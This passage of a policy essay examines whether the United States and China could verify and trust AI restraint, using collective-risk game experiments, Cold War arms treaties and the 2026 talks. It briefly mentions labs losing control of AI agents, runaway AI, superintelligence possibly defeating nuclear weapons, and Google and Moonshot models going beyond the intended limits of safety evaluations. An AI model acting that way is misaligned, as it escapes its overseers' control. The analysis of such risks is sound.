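Each country would still have to trust its rival's competence to control its own laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check that each was enforcing the rules on its own companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. American inspectors could count chips in Beijing, but they could hardly run a sting operation there without the Chinese government's help. A laboratory could also lose control of an AI agent even if inspectors had accounted for every chip.

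When a finding is ambiguous, a government may doubt whether its own side will act on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act when an opponent breaks an agreement because it wants to protect the negotiations. Automatic penalties may not solve this, because they give officials a reason not to find a breach. Bill Clinton said in 1998 that a law requiring sanctions put "enormous pressure" on officials to "fudge an evaluation of the facts", according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*.

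Each government also has to predict what its rival will do after a false alarm. China could comply fully and still lose the agreement if the United States started racing before anyone had investigated the alarm. Daley suggests deciding in advance what counts as a serious breach and what should follow, but someone would still have to judge whether the evidence met that standard. A complying government therefore has to trust its rival to investigate before retaliating. Inspectors can't verify that the rival will do so, because it makes that decision after they report.

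## Experiments on groups facing a shared loss

If a shared interest in avoiding disaster is enough to make people cooperate, people should cooperate when they will all lose money otherwise. Researchers have tested this mainly with games designed to resemble climate negotiations.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it all, depending on the group. The fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so nobody got their contributions back.

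Even with a 90% chance of loss, only about half the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version of the game. Most groups in the original experiment failed.

Some of those failures were sensible. Suppose, to simplify, that each player chooses once between giving a fair share (€20) and giving nothing, and expects the other five to either all give or all refuse. The table shows the player's expected earnings.

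| Chance of loss if the group fails | Give €20, and the others give too | Give €20, and the others don't | Give nothing | Confidence needed to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €18 | €36 | Giving never pays |
| 50% | €20 | €10 | €20 | 100% |
| 90% | €20 | €2 | €4 | 11% |

With a 10% chance of loss, the players were better off keeping their money and taking the risk. With a 50% chance, they gained nothing by cooperating. Only the groups facing a 90% chance had a strong shared interest in reaching the target, and for them the game was roughly a stag hunt that required very little confidence in the others. About half of these groups still missed the target. One likely reason is that the real game had ten rounds, so a player could give little at first and hope the others would make up the difference.

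### Known and uncertain danger thresholds

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a loss. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

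The students played for real money only once, after five practice rounds. Before contributing, each proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The instructions didn't mention climate change.

When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips. Giving these cost a player €6 and returned €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. If the other nine gave their shares, a player who gave nothing would save €5.25 but lose €15. If the others gave nothing, a player who gave 15 chips would waste €5.25. The game was therefore a stag hunt in which a player needed to be at least 35% confident that the others would give their shares for giving to be worthwhile.

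In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This reduction was worth €0.15 to each player, and the €0.05 payment raised the chip's value to €0.20. An expensive chip was therefore worth €2 to the group of ten but only €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it. The game was a prisoner's dilemma because the group did best by contributing all 200 chips, but each player did better by not contributing expensive ones.

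Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the players knew the size of the loss.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain. The theory predicted that players facing an uncertain threshold would give nothing. They gave about half as much as the other groups, with many giving exactly their ten cheap chips, but this was not enough to avoid the loss.

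Players said afterwards that trust mattered more to their decisions when they knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg think players trusted each other more in those groups because each could see that the others had a strong incentive to keep their word. Since the players were anonymous to each other, this is closer to confidence that others will comply than to reliance on their goodwill. Despite this incentive, two of the 200 players who knew the threshold gave much less than they had pledged, and each caused a group of ten to fail.

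### How much uncertainty is too much

The theory predicts that cooperation collapses once the threshold becomes uncertain enough. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *w* chips, one more chip reduces the expected loss by €15 ÷ *w*. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back, so contributing it is worthwhile only if *w* is less than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reported results for 500 students and five levels of uncertainty.

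| Threshold | Value to a player of one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Decisive if the group is one chip short | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 are the same as in the 2012 paper and probably come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

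### Which condition AI resembles

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be for its developers to lose control of it, so AI looks more like the games with an uncertain threshold. If American and Chinese leaders knew that a particular training run would cross that threshold, each would have a strong reason not to start it. When they know only that a run might cross it, they can tell themselves that one more is probably safe.

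The comparison is still too pessimistic, because a larger loss makes players tolerate more uncertainty. In the formula, a loss of €100 instead of €15 would raise the limit from about 16 chips to 105, so even a range of 100 to 200 would no longer prevent cooperation. A government that feared human extinction might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty. But no group in these experiments faced a loss that large compared with the cost of preventing it.

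Fewer players also means less free-riding. In a group of ten, a player gets a tenth of the total benefit of their own contribution. If the United States and China were the only two countries that mattered, each would get about half the benefit of its own restraint. There would then be fewer cases in which a sacrifice was worthwhile for the two together but not for the country making it.

The experiments were also easier than the real problem because every player knew that a threshold existed and what range it lay in, whereas AI researchers disagree about both. It isn't clear how much this matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies that compared how groups did when they knew the odds of each possible threshold and when they didn't. Some found that groups did worse without the odds, and others found no significant difference.

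### Replications, warnings and pledges

Governments can also learn and respond over time, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players couldn't do. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a ten-round game like Milinski's with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Players in groups of six started with $40 each and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group's contributions missed a threshold. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups raised that much, but only 30% did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Those groups still had close to an even chance of missing the threshold.

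Some groups got a surprise warning halfway through. When it narrowed the range to $84–$156, 40% of groups raised $120, compared with 70% when it narrowed the range to $108–$132. There were only ten groups in each condition, so neither figure was significantly different from 30%, although the more precise warning significantly increased contributions.

A larger study, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, shows that a known threshold isn't always enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 40 tokens each.

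| Threshold | Groups that raised the known or average threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 100% |
| 50 to 150 tokens | 80% |
| 150 tokens | 64% |
| 100 to 200 tokens | 28% |

Raising 100 tokens took half of the group's money, and most groups managed it even when they were unsure of the threshold. Raising 150 took three-quarters, and more than a third of groups failed even though they knew the exact threshold. So knowing exactly where the danger begins would help less if avoiding it required a very large sacrifice.

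Other groups in the study learned halfway through that the threshold was about 150 tokens instead of about 100. They gave more, but only 28% to 36% of these groups reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was. An AI accident might similarly lead the two countries to do more, but not enough. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, didn't show how much more capability would make a loss of control permanent. Even a much clearer warning could come too late if the two countries had already built most of what they needed to reach that level.

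Talking seems to help when players know the threshold. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, a computer made three members of each group contribute heavily at first while the other three paid nothing, which left them richer. When the players took over, the rich ones still paid much less than the poor ones. Letting everyone make non-binding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of reaching the threshold, because the rich players could offer to make up the difference and the poor ones were willing to believe them.

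But pledges are less informative when players have an incentive to break them. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players who were uncertain of the threshold proposed a higher target than players who knew it, but gave about half as much. Many of the uncertain players said they had used their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. This fits the earlier finding that cheap talk can help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

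### An experiment on an AI race

These games leave out competition, since no player gains by being ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested competition directly by pairing people recruited online as rival companies developing a technology. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The instructions described a "technological race" but didn't say it was about AI.

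In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, or the players split it if they were level. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time.

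Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the strongest was that players copied each other. After the opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 2.4 times as high, allowing for the risk level and the players' positions in the race.

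The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers warn that none of these patterns proves cause and effect.

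The experiment can't show whether the threat of a shared catastrophe would restrain rivals, because each player's risky choices endangered only that player. A player who always chose Safe could lose the race but could never suffer a setback.

The rules also greatly rewarded a small breach. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points, including half of the 100-point prize. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 points, even with the maximum risk set at 90%. The players' risk-taking is therefore not surprising. The experiment shows how people behave when a slight lead wins the whole prize and they have little reason to fear their rival's accidents.

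### Small stakes and no enemies

The stakes in all these experiments were tiny. Barrett and Dannenberg's students stood to lose about €15, and the AI-race players could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. Leaders deciding whether to risk a catastrophe might be more careful than these players, but they would also have more to gain from winning. The comparisons between conditions are probably more informative than the success rates themselves. For example, the finding that uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation harder seems more likely to apply to governments than the 80% cooperation rate when the threshold was known.

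Governments are also not individuals, and some researchers have tried to allow for this by dividing the players into "countries". *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) used six countries of three players each. In the Max Planck Society's article about his work, *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski argues that the games capture the basic interaction at climate summits even though real negotiations are much more complex. This defence is reasonable for climate change, where no country expects to dominate the others by emitting more carbon dioxide, but it is harder to accept for AI, where a country that holds back may fear that others will dominate it.

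The players were anonymous, often complete strangers, with no history of enmity and no reason to think that anyone in the group wished them harm. In the ten-round games, they could see after each round what everyone had contributed, so nobody could cheat in secret, whereas the United States and China would need inspectors to learn as much about each other. These conditions favoured cooperation, yet many groups still failed. Hostility and secrecy would probably make failure more common, although *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* mentions one study in which uncertainty increased cooperation when two groups faced each other.

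## Agreements between adversaries, from the 1963 test ban to the 2026 US–China talks

The players in those experiments were strangers with no reason to fear one another. American and Soviet leaders feared each other a great deal, yet they made agreements, some of which lasted. Ordering these agreements by how much a party would have lost if the other had cheated helps explain why some worked. In the formula for required confidence, this loss is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a rival that doesn't. A government needs no confidence in its rival if it would lose nothing, but it needs a great deal if it might lose a war.

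### Acts worth doing alone

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so Washington gained from better Soviet locks even if Moscow gave nothing back. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

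Self-interest wasn't always enough, though. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), circumstances also tended to favour sharing the locks with China and Pakistan, but American experts had little history of dealing with their counterparts there, which hindered sharing. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch once it had better control over them, which could make an accident more likely overall.

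Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each government would reduce the dangers of its own AI because its security requires it, whatever the other does. He considers trust between the two "both unrealistic and unnecessary".

Talks would still be useful, because each country could learn from the other's methods and see what the other was doing about safety. Without such information, Sheehan thinks, leaders will assume that the rival has given up all precautions to win the race. American officials can't just take China's word that it takes some danger very seriously, but they can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about it. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed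 to its intentions. This has some importance in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a competitor that understands the danger has its own reason to slow down.

Sheehan also offers a rough test for what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Suppose, as before, that Chinese AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do the United States 100 units of harm, and that Chinese domination would do it 30 units. Making Chinese AI 25% safer would reduce the expected harm from a catastrophe from 10 to 7.5. The United States would therefore gain by sharing the technique unless doing so raised the chance of Chinese domination by more than about 8 percentage points.

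The calculation leaves out the worry about Pakistan, that safer technology can encourage risk-taking. RAND applies this worry to AI by comparing safety techniques to seat belts that let a driver go faster. If China took a third more risks because the AI was safer, the chance of a catastrophe would return to 10%.

Both countries are already taking some safety measures in parallel. Sheehan describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing that, in his view, has not dramatically slowed innovation. In the United States, six companies have signed an accord on AI safety with the Trump administration. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures don't depend on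 what the other country does or require anyone to give up a lead. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and he concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough.

He also insists that the talks must not become a bargain in which China does more about safety in return for American chips. He argues that a country that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly and badly. This is convincing about research but less so about a limit on computing power, because a switched-off data centre is equally harmless whether its owner acted out of conviction or to get something in return.

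### Lines of communication

A warning line requires a little more of a rival, because it is useless unless somebody answers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct link, the original hotline, which carried typed messages. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship in the Mediterranean, the US Navy sent aircraft toward it, and President Lyndon Johnson told Soviet leaders over the link that the planes were only going to investigate. The Soviet leaders didn't need to think well of Johnson to find this useful, because they could watch what the planes did next and neither side wanted a war over the ship.

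The American and Chinese armed forces have a similar line, the Defense Telephone Link. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on it, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that calls on an AI hotline could also go unanswered in a politically sensitive incident. China has suspended other exchanges to show its anger, including military and law-enforcement talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

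In 1967, both governments worried that one side would misread the movement of the planes. In 2023, one government was accusing the other, so the accused had less reason to answer the call. Many AI incidents could resemble the 2023 case. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want an explanation at once, while Washington might prefer to say nothing until it knew what had happened and who was to blame.

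A government needs very little confidence in its rival to set up such a line, but more to rely on it. Suppose staffing the line costs 1 and a warning that gets through saves 50. The line is worth having if there is at least a 2% chance that the other side will use it properly. Now suppose a government seems to be under cyberattack and delays its response to wait for an explanation. If an explanation would save 50 and a pointless delay would lose 20, waiting makes sense only if the chance of getting an explanation is at least 20/70, or about 29%.

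### Shared safety research

Joint research exposes governments to more serious risks than a missed call does. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Sheehan's parallel efforts are mostly coordination. Collaboration on AI safety has four risks. The table illustrates them with examples from Bucknall and colleagues, except for the hacking test, which comes from RAND.

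| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| The research makes AI more capable everywhere | Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and also more useful |
| The rival gains more than the country that is ahead | A test of how well a model can hack also helps a developer train a model to hack |
| The work exposes secrets | A test of whether a model can help build nuclear or biological weapons may draw on sensitive knowledge |
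| A partner does deliberate harm | One side hides a backdoor in software that both will use |

By these criteria, Bucknall and colleagues find that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for rivals to work on together. Agreed procedures for reporting incidents, for instance, reveal little about how to build a better model. RAND also favours work on procedures, and points out that the United States could learn from China in this area, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

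The two differ over technical work. RAND thinks avoiding it may be safer, because even research on how models work inside has occasionally led to more efficient designs. It argues that even if talented Chinese researchers will soon discover the same things, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if progress speeds up. This is a good argument against sharing most safety techniques, but a weaker one against research on verification, because a way of proving what a chip has been doing is of little use to a country until its rival accepts the proof.

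The Cold War record supports work on verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control. In a slower example from Daley, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The scientists could start before governments had agreed on a ban because testing instruments did not commit any government to a limit. Daley wants American and Chinese experts to do the same for AI but doubts that they have two decades.

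Rivals can also guard against each other while they cooperate. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The host country could inspect the plane beforehand to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying the plane itself. These rules made it much harder for the visitors to see more than they were entitled to, so the host had less need to trust them. But the rules couldn't keep members in the treaty, and the United States and Russia have both left.

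Researchers outside government cooperate much more freely. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. Rival governments can allow this work at very little risk, provided it avoids the dangers in the table.

### Three inspections or seven

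Agreements to limit weapons expose each party to a bigger loss. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. A test in the open air is hard to hide because it scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect far from the site. An underground test shakes the earth, but seismologists couldn't always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

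According to Daley, neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, and every extra visit was also another chance to spy. Even so, some arithmetic shows how much the difference might have mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 suspicious tremors a year, including any secret tests, and that inspectors choose which ones to visit at random and always recognise a test when they get there.

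| Secret tests in a year | Chance that three inspections find at least one | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

In the earlier calculations, deterring cheating required a 33% chance of detection when racing alone was worth 10, and a 91% chance when it was worth 200. If a useful testing programme needed five explosions, three inspections would therefore deter a Soviet Union with little to gain from cheating, but it would take seven to deter one with a great deal to gain. People arguing over the number of inspections could easily have been disagreeing about how much the Soviet Union wanted to cheat.

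The negotiators never settled that dispute, and they also disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so they left underground tests out. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could monitor the others without their permission. Both superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

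The 1963 test ban worked because both governments were under pressure to reduce radioactive fallout and each could check from outside that the other was keeping its word. It also required much less confidence than a complete ban would have, because a country could comply and still improve its weapons by testing underground. An AI agreement modelled on the treaty would limit only what governments can see for themselves, such as the largest data centres. Developers would then have a reason to move to smaller sites and better algorithms, just as weapons designers had a reason to test underground.

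### Promises that nobody could check

On paper, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further than the test ban. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

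Shared interest alone did not stop the Soviet government from making biological weapons, though it seems more likely to restrain their use and production than those of any other weapon, because the diseases they spread can infect the country that made them. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped making such weapons. He had reasons to present himself in a good light, but if his account is true, each side's fear of the other can persist under a treaty that neither side can check.

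The United States had less to lose from the breach than its scale suggests. President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty committed the country to a limit it had already chosen. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. This helps explain why Washington signed without inspections. An American government that gave up a lead in AI on the same terms would be relying on its rival's word for something it valued far more.

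The convention still has no standing verification system. Daley explains that this is partly because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Later negotiations over a system of checks also broke down through ordinary politics, including disputes about commercial secrets, export controls and research on defences against biological weapons. Daley thinks a large AI data centre falls somewhere between a missile silo and a brewery, because inspectors can find the building fairly easily but can't easily tell what people are doing inside.

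The wording of a promise can also make it impossible to check. When Xi visited Washington in 2015, the two countries promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither country trusts the other to judge "intent". Even perfect evidence of who broke into a computer would not show what a government knew or wanted. The American accusation in September 2026 that the Chinese government was probably aware of campaigns to copy American AI models raises the same difficulty.

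### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the Beijing summit in May they discussed AI, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on it, but they signed nothing, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The dialogue took place in September, shortly before Xi came to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes it as the countries' first on AI, although Biden administration officials had met a Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and placed them within trade consultations. Sheehan's advice to keep safety separate from bargaining will be hard to follow if the same officials handle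 both.

There was some reason to expect more from the talks than in May. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch, noted that models from Google and from the Chinese company Moonshot had also gone beyond the intended limits of safety evaluations. China's leaders, who had seen runaway AI as an American problem, now had a Chinese example. Welch still advised low expectations because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models, but he thought the talks could prepare for more serious coordination later.

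The September summit produced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two sides could also work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said that China was willing to keep up the exchanges (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

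The incident channel is the 2026 counterpart of the 1963 hotline, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whether anyone answers an alert would depend on these arrangements.

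In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing methods, which would require similarly little of either country. The Straits Times quotes him as adding that "our interests will not always coincide", but the exchange would rely on interests the two countries share.

The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later at first sounds more ambitious. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports him saying that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. If the two armed forces took this literally, it would be a limit on weapons.

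But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese readout mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. According to the same article, human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once or has to confirm every strike. At the end of November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

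Checking compliance would be very difficult even if the understanding were written down. The only difference between a drone that waits for a person to approve its target and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which its owner can change on the first day of a war. Armed forces would be tempted to change it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If both armed forces kept people in charge anyway, because their generals didn't want weapons that choose their own targets, the understanding would be another case of safety in parallel. If keeping people in charge meant losing battles, the understanding would have even less to hold it up than the Biological Weapons Convention, which is at least a written treaty.

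The 2026 US–China talks have one precedent, the November 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise is relatively easy to keep, because leaders give up very little by reserving the launch decision for themselves and have strong reason to want that control.

After returning to Washington, Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

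| Step | What a country could lose if the other didn't do its part | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks | Officials' time | A first session in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical knowledge | Bessent expected it |
| Incident channel | Very little, unless it delays a response to wait for a message | Agreed in September, with the triggers undefined |
| Human control of major military actions | Possibly a battle | A spoken understanding, as Bessent described it |
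| Joint guardrails | Depends on what they are | Announced without details |

Nothing in the table limits how capable either country's AI may become, so governments that distrust each other could agree to all of it. For the same reason, keeping to it would be only weak evidence that they could agree to slow down. In early December, Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20* reported that Trump was likely to meet Xi again at the Group of 20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting since May.

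### What former negotiators think is feasible

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled two groups of experts on what an official dialogue could achieve. One had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was taking part in Track II talks on AI safety, which are unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries. Both groups rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

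The former officials and the Track II group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the officials thought it much less likely to work. The officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software, which both countries rely on. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

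It is hard to say which group to believe. The former officials have seen a balloon or a visit to Taiwan end months of work, but some may underestimate how much AI incidents have changed the mood. People who take part in unofficial talks on AI safety have probably persuaded themselves that such talks can succeed, and they do not face the pressures that a government delegation does.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

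- the danger that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on AI models;
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists;
- nuclear risk.

The first three concern harm by a third party, so neither government has to give up anything it wants to use against the other. Experts can also discuss them technically. Xi's September remark about preventing misuse suggests that China might accept the same starting point. None of the four is a limit on frontier AI, and Kimmel thinks a treaty is unlikely in the near term.

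Even on these topics, the governments could meet for years without doing much. Kimmel notes that both may want to talk without acting, for example so they can announce a success at a difficult summit or look responsible. They may also use the same words to mean different things. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may have been thinking partly of protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. An American who heard only a promise about runaway AI would expect more from China than Xi had offered.

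### Parity and mutual vulnerability

Daley borrows verification methods from the Cold War but warns that the strategic situation may be different. Some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. An AI race that might leave one country with a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

Parity makes it easier to write a fair agreement, because equal limits then require equal sacrifices. But adversaries have sometimes reached agreements without it. In 1961 the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, yet only two years later the two countries agreed to the hotline and the test ban. Under the naval treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of large warships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have, though it announced in 1934 that it would leave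 the treaty.

A country that is behind and expects to catch up is harder to persuade to accept any limit. China refused to sign the test ban in 1963 and exploded its first atomic bomb the following year. Kimmel writes that China now appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind, and considers this a closer parallel to AI than the treaties that hopeful proposals cite. When Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, KJZZ reports. This suggests that China would resist an AI pause while it was slightly behind, and that the Americans would be less willing to accept one once China had caught up.

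Mutual vulnerability matters more to the argument, because it limits the loss from being cheated. When the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, the United States could still have destroyed the Soviet Union. Every Cold War agreement described here had that protection, and an agreement on frontier AI would have it too as long as neither country's AI could defeat the other's nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence could do so. In that case, a government that held back while its rival cheated might lose everything, and the Cold War agreements would not be a good guide to how much confidence it should demand. If superintelligence could not defeat nuclear weapons, a cheat would gain wealth and influence but would still be exposed to retaliation, and the comparison with the Cold War would be much closer than the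 objection implies.

Both countries are also vulnerable to a runaway AI, whoever builds it. This gives them a reason to want restraint but doesn't replace the ability to retaliate. A government can carry out a nuclear threat or hold back, depending on what its rival does. It couldn't do that with an AI it didn't control.

Nobody yet knows whether a lead in AI would last, and Daley thinks this uncertainty could make a modest agreement possible. In his example, the United States and China would warn each other before large training runs, without limiting them. A government that isn't sure of winning, or of staying ahead if it does, may give warnings in order to receive them. Once one country believed its lead was permanent, it would have little reason to give warnings, even though the other would want them more than ever.
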